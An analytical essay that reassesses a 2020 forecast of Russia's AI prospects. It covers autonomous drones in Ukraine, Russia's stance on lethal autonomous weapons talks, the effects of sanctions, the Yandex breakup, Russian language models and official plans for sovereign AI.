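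Russia's strength, on this evidence, is spreading simple AI quickly through a large force. Chatham House (2021) partly anticipated this when it described the Russian approach as evolutionary, with AI amplifying established ways of fighting. CSIS found that Russia does not compete in frontier AI and builds on freely available American, European and Chinese models. Companies that serve both civilian and military customers integrate AI best, because they have more data and more chances to test. This fits badly with the Carnegie paper, which treats military AI as a separate sector and focuses on state programmes and large defence companies as its sources of strength.

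Both CSIS studies rely on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, Russian official sources and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, many of them run by people who develop or promote the equipment. The Ukrainians may have reason to stress the threat, and the developers may have reason to exaggerate their success. The studies are still better evidence than Markotkin and Chernenko had, because analysts can now check the claims against recovered drones and combat results.

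Their claim therefore holds in a limited form. In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, Marcinek and Han (2023) still treated Russian "pockets of excellence" in AI and robotics as a possibility to guard against. If CSIS is right about the V2U, Russia now has one such pocket in the battlefield use of autonomous drones, but it was behind Ukraine in managing its drones as a force.

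### Russia's case against a ban

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without a further human decision. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has discussed them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Markotkin and Chernenko report that by 2020 thirty countries wanted restrictions on LAWS. Russia thought it was too early to discuss restrictions, because states had not agreed on terminology and the weapons did not yet exist.

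Russia accepted that people should keep some control over such weapons, but it wanted each state to decide the form of that control. It also officially held that the talks should "explore possibilities to use this weapon type", so it was not simply waiting for better definitions. Chernenko and Markotkin attribute this to the interests of the defence industry and regard it as normal for a country that makes drones. Nocetti, who is harsher, writes that Russia and the United States blocked any move towards a ban in autumn 2018, and he links Russia's reluctance to a lack of scruples about using the weapons.

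The Russian position has serious arguments in its favor. A treaty has to define what it bans, and a ban on LAWS would be hard to verify because a software change could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one. Russia's mission in Geneva added in a July 2022 letter to the GGE chair that such weapons feel no panic or desire for revenge, and that greater accuracy could reduce harm to civilians.

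States can define LAWS while they negotiate, so the lack of a definition is a poor reason not to start talks. A rule requiring human control loses most of its value if each state decides what counts as control. A government could count the order to launch as sufficient, and no other state could show that it had broken the rule. The argument that LAWS do not exist was doubtful even in 2020, when Markotkin and Chernenko wrote of "successful LAWS projects" in the United States, Israel and Britain. If the V2U works as CSIS believes, Russia has since used such a weapon. The objection that verification is difficult has held up best.

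### Ethics at UNESCO and votes at the UN

Russia was more cooperative on general norms. It sent officials from the foreign, defence and economic ministries to the GGE, but a scientist, Maxim Fedorov of the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, represented it in UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. Fedorov called for a move "from polarity to international cooperation". Nocetti observes that the Russian authorities preferred to leave ethics to scientists because they thought it could constrain military operations.

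UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. It states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Russia has also kept civilian and military rules separate at home. A draft AI law that the government put out for discussion in March 2026 exempts defence and security.

Chernenko and Markotkin suggest that the GGE could lead to more than this, since similar formats had produced bans on cluster bombs, napalm, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Of these, only blinding lasers are really a good example, as states banned them in 1995 through a protocol to the weapons convention. Another protocol, from 1980, restricts the use of incendiary weapons such as napalm but does not ban them outright.

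The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs were negotiated outside the convention. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict mines, and governments that wanted a ban negotiated the Ottawa treaty of 1997 separately. Norway started a similar process for cluster bombs, which led to a treaty in 2008. Russia joined neither treaty. A group of willing states can get around a forum that works by consensus in this way, but the resulting treaty does not bind countries that stay out.

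Supporters of rules on LAWS have since taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly passed resolutions on LAWS by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia voting against both. The United States supported both, so the two countries' positions were no longer as close as Markotkin and Chernenko had described. In November 2025, however, the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

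The resolutions do not create a treaty. The GGE had until the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 to propose elements of an agreement, and under the consensus rule Russia could block one there on its own.

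## Whether the forecast held after sanctions and war

Markotkin and Chernenko expected Russia to do well in some fields of AI if conditions were favourable. A year and a half after they published, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States and its allies cut off much of the foreign technology and money that Russian AI relied on.

The paper does not mention sanctions, chip supply or emigration. The war was hard to foresee in 2020, but Western sanctions had restricted Sberbank's borrowing abroad since 2014, and Russia already depended on foreign technology. Zhores and Christofari, the two supercomputers that the paper presents as signs of progress, both used chips from the American company Nvidia. Chernenko and Markotkin discuss recruiting specialists from abroad but not how many Russians were leaving. They also report RDIF's plan to take Russian AI companies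 into international markets without considering whether those markets would stay open.

### How sanctions affect AI

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. On 24 February 2022 the United States began to require licences for a wide range of chip exports to Russia, including chips that other countries make with American technology. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (Dubow, 2023) reports that Nvidia stopped selling in Russia.

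The rules also affected Russian-designed processors. TSMC, which made the Elbrus and Baikal chips, stopped delivering them. The newest versions needed a 16-nanometre process, but Mikron, the main Russian chipmaker, could manage 90 nanometres at best (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing). Russian buyers still get some foreign chips through intermediaries in other countries. Sanctions therefore raise the price of computing and limit its scale, but do not stop it.

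Foreign capital disappeared almost as fast. On 28 February 2022 the Nasdaq exchange suspended trading in Yandex's shares and the United States imposed blocking sanctions on RDIF. The United States imposed the same sanctions on Sberbank on 6 April. Yandex, RDIF and Sberbank were three of the six founders of the AI Russia Alliance.

Many specialists also left. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were outside Russia and that some 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. Russia loses less when emigrants keep their Russian jobs than when they join foreign competitors, at least while the arrangement lasts. The 100,000 figure covers all IT specialists, so it doesn't measure how many AI researchers Russia lost.

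### The break-up of Yandex

The paper's optimistic forecast for commercial AI depended more on Yandex than on any other private company. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent finished selling the Russian business to Russian investors for about 475 billion roubles. The price was roughly half the market value, because Russia demands a large discount when owners from "unfriendly" countries sell.

The parent renamed itself Nebius Group and kept a data centre in Finland, about 1,300 employees and several young businesses, including a developer of driverless cars now called Avride. In September 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing power worth $17.4 billion through 2031. That is more than five times the investment planned in Sberbank's whole AI road map, although the Microsoft figure is expected revenue.

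Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won the contract, both because of sanctions and because no global corporation would want Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. The people Markotkin and Chernenko counted among Russia's assets thus built an internationally competitive AI business, but in another country.

### The measures of 2020, updated

Several of the paper's indicators have improved since 2020, some of them a lot.

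| Measure | Value in the paper | Later value | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 supercomputers | 3 (November 2019) | 7 (2024) | none |
| Papers at leading AI conferences | 30 (2018) | 111 (2024) | 500 |
| AI specialists trained in a year | 650 (2018) | 3,800 (2023) | 6,000 |

The supercomputer count comes from Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Russia: Technologies and Markets*, a Higher School of Economics (HSE) study that went to print in July 2024. The study lists 171 machines in the United States and 80 in China. By this measure, Russia's count rose from 2.6 to 4.1 percent of the American number and from 1.3 to 8.8 percent of the Chinese, which would mean it had partly caught up with both leaders while under sanctions.

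That conclusion would be wrong, because Russia already had its seven machines in November 2021, before the invasion. China's count fell mostly because Chinese owners stopped submitting their computers to the voluntary list. Russian owners now have a similar reason not to submit theirs, since American officials could see from a public entry which chips had reached Russia despite sanctions. The count was already a rough indicator in 2020 and is now nearly useless for comparing these countries. The number of data centres is a little more informative. Gokhberg and colleagues give 297 for Russia, 449 for China and about 5,300 for the United States in 2023, but they don't compare the centres' size.

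Conference papers are a better test because foreign reviewers decide what to accept. The science ministry counted 111 for 2024, which implies growth of 24 percent a year since 2018. Reaching 500 in 2030 required 26 percent a year from 2018 and now requires 29 percent. The conferences have also grown. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted about 1,000 papers in 2018 and about 4,000 in 2024. If the others grew at a similar rate, Russian researchers publish almost four times as many papers as in 2018 but have about the same share of the field.

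Training has gone better than planned. Rudnik, Abashkin and colleagues (2025) surveyed universities for another HSE study, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia: Development and Application*, and counted 3,800 graduates of AI programmes in 2023. Steady growth towards 6,000 would have produced only about 1,600 by then. Another 64,600 people graduated from other programmes that included a module on AI. The original goal also covered continuing education, but the increase is too large for this difference in definition to explain all of it. Many organisations that use AI still reported a shortage of specialists. Demand may have grown faster than supply, or too many graduates may have left.

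Start-ups are harder to track. More of them received state grants in 2022 than Tracxn, a database for investors, had counted in the whole country in 2020, but the agency that awarded the grants may define a start-up differently.

Gokhberg and colleagues still list Russian companies among the international leaders in driverless cars, as Markotkin and Chernenko did, but give no test results or ranking to support this. The break-up of Yandex also divided the country's best-known driverless-car team. Avride went to Nebius and partnered with the American taxi company Uber, while Yandex kept a separate group in Russia, so any lead the original team had in 2020 now belongs partly to a foreign company.

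### The goals for 2024 and their revision

Since the 2019 strategy set few numerical targets of its own, a verdict on its first deadline depends on who does the counting.

| Goal for 2024 | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more research | Met | Science ministry's counts of articles and conference papers |
| Significantly more specialists | Met, but a shortage remains | Rudnik and colleagues |
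| High-performance data centres | Partly met; too little capacity to train and run AI | Gokhberg and colleagues |
| Processors equal to foreign ones | Missed; no technology or equipment to make advanced chips | Gokhberg and colleagues |
| Necessary legal conditions | Partly met; new liability rules in July 2024, but rules for data still missing | Gokhberg and colleagues |

All these judgements come from the Russian state or a state university, so the successes are less certain and the admitted failures more convincing. The pattern also fits the sanctions, since Russia did worst where it needed foreign factories and best where it mainly needed teachers, students and researchers.

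Another goal of the strategy was worldwide use of open-source software libraries coordinated by Russians. CatBoost, Yandex's library for making predictions from tables of data, arguably meets this goal, but Yandex released it in 2017, two years before the strategy.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024. According to Gokhberg and colleagues, the new version prioritized computing capacity, advanced development, research teams and faster adoption in the economy and government. It also added principles of safety and responsibility for decisions that AI systems make, along with voluntary certification.

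The revision set figures for 2030, which partly addressed the old complaint about vague goals. Russia was to have at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) of supercomputing capacity for AI, up from 0.073 in 2022. Universities were to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, about two and a half times the earlier goal of 6,000. The graduate target requires growth of 22 percent a year from the 2023 level, which looks possible after the recent increase. The computing target requires growth of 39 percent a year from 2022, under sanctions aimed at this equipment. Even meeting it would leave Russia far behind the United States, where a single machine, Frontier, passed one exaflop in 2022.

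### Russian language models

The paper appeared before large language models became central to the AI industry and does not discuss them. They are now the most visible civilian field in which to look for a local leader. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a 2023 report by the Moscow consultancy Yakov & Partners, counted Russia among only about ten countries actively developing their own foundation models for generative AI, the large general models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Sberbank has GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, and Yandex has its own family of language models.

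Being one of ten producers is an achievement for a country under sanctions, but it is not leadership. According to Dubow, GigaChat had 18 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Russian technology bloggers who compared the local models with ChatGPT overwhelmingly preferred ChatGPT, although GigaChat seemed to do better in longer conversations in Russian.

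Those comparisons are several generations old. In November 2025 Sberbank released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra with 702 billion parameters, 39 times as many as in 2023. It uses only about 36 billion of them at a time, a common way of saving computation. Sberbank can evidently train a large model, but size alone does not make a model good. In July 2026 Kiselev described GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. His evidence concerns who uses the model, so it reveals little about how well the model works, but it does weigh against any claim of commercial leadership.

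Dubow identifies two handicaps besides chips. Russian accounts for about 5 percent of online text, so developers who avoid English-language material have much less text for training their models. Developers must also suppress politically sensitive answers. In 2023, for example, GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alice refused to discuss even what Russia was doing to promote AI research.

A company can get around the shortage of data and computing by building on an existing model. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, from the published weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This is a sensible way to save money, but it makes the Yandex model harder to call "sovereign".

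Computer vision has a better record of international success. NtechLab, a Moscow company, won two of the three prizes in a face-recognition contest held by an American intelligence research agency in 2017. The European Union sanctioned the company in 2023. NtechLab's win came before the paper, which does not mention computer vision, so it can hardly count as a successful forecast. The autonomous drones in Ukraine remain a stronger example of what Markotkin and Chernenko had in mind.

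### The official case for sovereign AI

At Sberbank's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, Putin said that Russia must not end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports. This fear is reasonable after Nvidia and TSMC withdrew. A hospital or power company that depends on a foreign model could lose access if another government decided to cut it off. Putin also argued that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing. That is plausible too, although a government that controls its own models can influence its citizens in the same way.

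Independence in AI is hard to pay for because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, and Russian developers have a much smaller market than their American and Chinese rivals. Putin told the government to create conditions for rapid, widespread use of AI, which would form "the economic basis" for investment in sovereign models. He also called for data centres and for large and small nuclear power plants to supply AI.

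The plan is coherent but may be circular. Rudnik and colleagues found that high cost was the main barrier to adopting AI and that equipment was the largest expense. Sanctions make equipment more expensive, which holds back the adoption that is supposed to pay for the models. State bodies could break the circle by buying Russian models regardless of price, but developers would then have less reason to match foreign products.

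Putin acknowledged that the most advanced models cost more and more, that their commercial success was uncertain and that banks lending to such projects took a risk. German Gref, whose bank is both a lender and a developer, was less worried, telling the business daily *Vedomosti* that the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis. In RIA Novosti's *Gref Noted Progress in the Development of AI in 2026* (2026), he said that progress in AI had sped up two to three times that year. If he is right, a country that keeps up its old pace is falling behind faster than before.

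*Putin Proposed Updating Russia's AI Strategy to 2036* (Balakirev, 2026) reports that Putin also proposed a new version of the national strategy, which would run to 2036 instead of 2030. An extension would be normal planning, but it could also let the government drop the 2030 targets before anyone can check whether they were met.

*Large AI Spaces and Russia's Strategy*, a 2022 Russian scholarly article, argues that the world is dividing into two AI blocs. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, form one under American and European leadership. The other relies on Chinese technology and money and attracts countries whose access to the West is shrinking, including Russia. The article looks for forms of cooperation that would let Russia develop AI and keep its technological sovereignty. These aims conflict, because a Russian model that runs on Chinese chips or is built from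 Chinese weights is less exposed to American pressure but gives China leverage over Russia.

### Sanctions or institutions

Kiselev, an economist, thinks the main problem is older than the sanctions. He accepts that war, sanctions and emigration widened the gap, but traces it to weak property rights, dependent courts and concentrated power. In 2016, at a forum session that Kiselev helped organise for Sberbank, the American historian of science Loren Graham told his Russian hosts that they wanted "the milk without the cow". Graham meant that Russia was good at inventing technology but bad at turning it into business, because it lacked the institutions that protect entrepreneurs.

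Kiselev's best evidence concerns timing. Russian spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, through the years before the first sanctions, the milder sanctions after 2014 and the severe ones after 2022. If sanctions were the main cause of the lag, one would expect spending to fall as they tightened. In 2020 Russia's stock market was worth 45 percent of GDP, against 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States. Patents show a similar early gap. *Large AI Spaces and Russia's Strategy* gives 387 Russian AI patent applications, against 23,500 American and 103,900 Chinese, from data that mostly predate the invasion.

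His examples of successful emigrants are weaker evidence. Nebius and Plata, a digital bank that former employees of Russia's Tinkoff founded in Latin America, escaped Russian institutions and Western sanctions at the same time, so their success doesn't show which of the two had held them back.

Iran is a more useful comparison. According to Kiselev, Iranian technology companies boomed in the 2010s while sanctions kept foreign rivals out, then collapsed after members of the elite seized them. Since Iran was under sanctions during both the boom and the collapse, the seizures are the more likely cause of the collapse. But these companies were mostly local versions of Amazon and Uber, which need customers and programmers far more than advanced chips. Sanctions can cripple a company training large models because it depends on those chips, even if they also keep out its foreign rivals.

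China is the hardest case for Kiselev's argument. He writes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he names DeepSeek, a Chinese company, beside ChatGPT as a force transforming the world economy. China concentrates power and also faces American restrictions on chips, so neither condition is enough by itself to keep a country from becoming a leader in AI. China's huge market, large chip industry and fierce competition between companies probably offset much of the disadvantage. Russia has much less of all three, and this explanation is closer to Markotkin and Chernenko's comparison of resources than to Kiselev's theory.

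A better test would compare kinds of AI work inside Russia. Sanctions should most harm work that needs many advanced chips, such as training large models, and do much less harm to mathematical research or software that runs on ordinary computers. Weak property rights should hurt both kinds of work, especially at private companies with something worth seizing. Conference papers and graduates increased while processor development failed, which suggests that sanctions matter a great deal for hardware. The sale of Yandex at half price suggests that weak property rights also matter, though the sale would not have happened without the war.

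Neither explanation fully accounts for emigration. Some specialists left because their foreign employers had closed or their payments had stopped working, but others left to avoid mobilisation or because they opposed the war. Asking emigrants why they left and tracking who returned would help to separate these causes. An easing of sanctions would provide better evidence. If chips became available again but private investors and founders stayed away, Kiselev's explanation would look much stronger.
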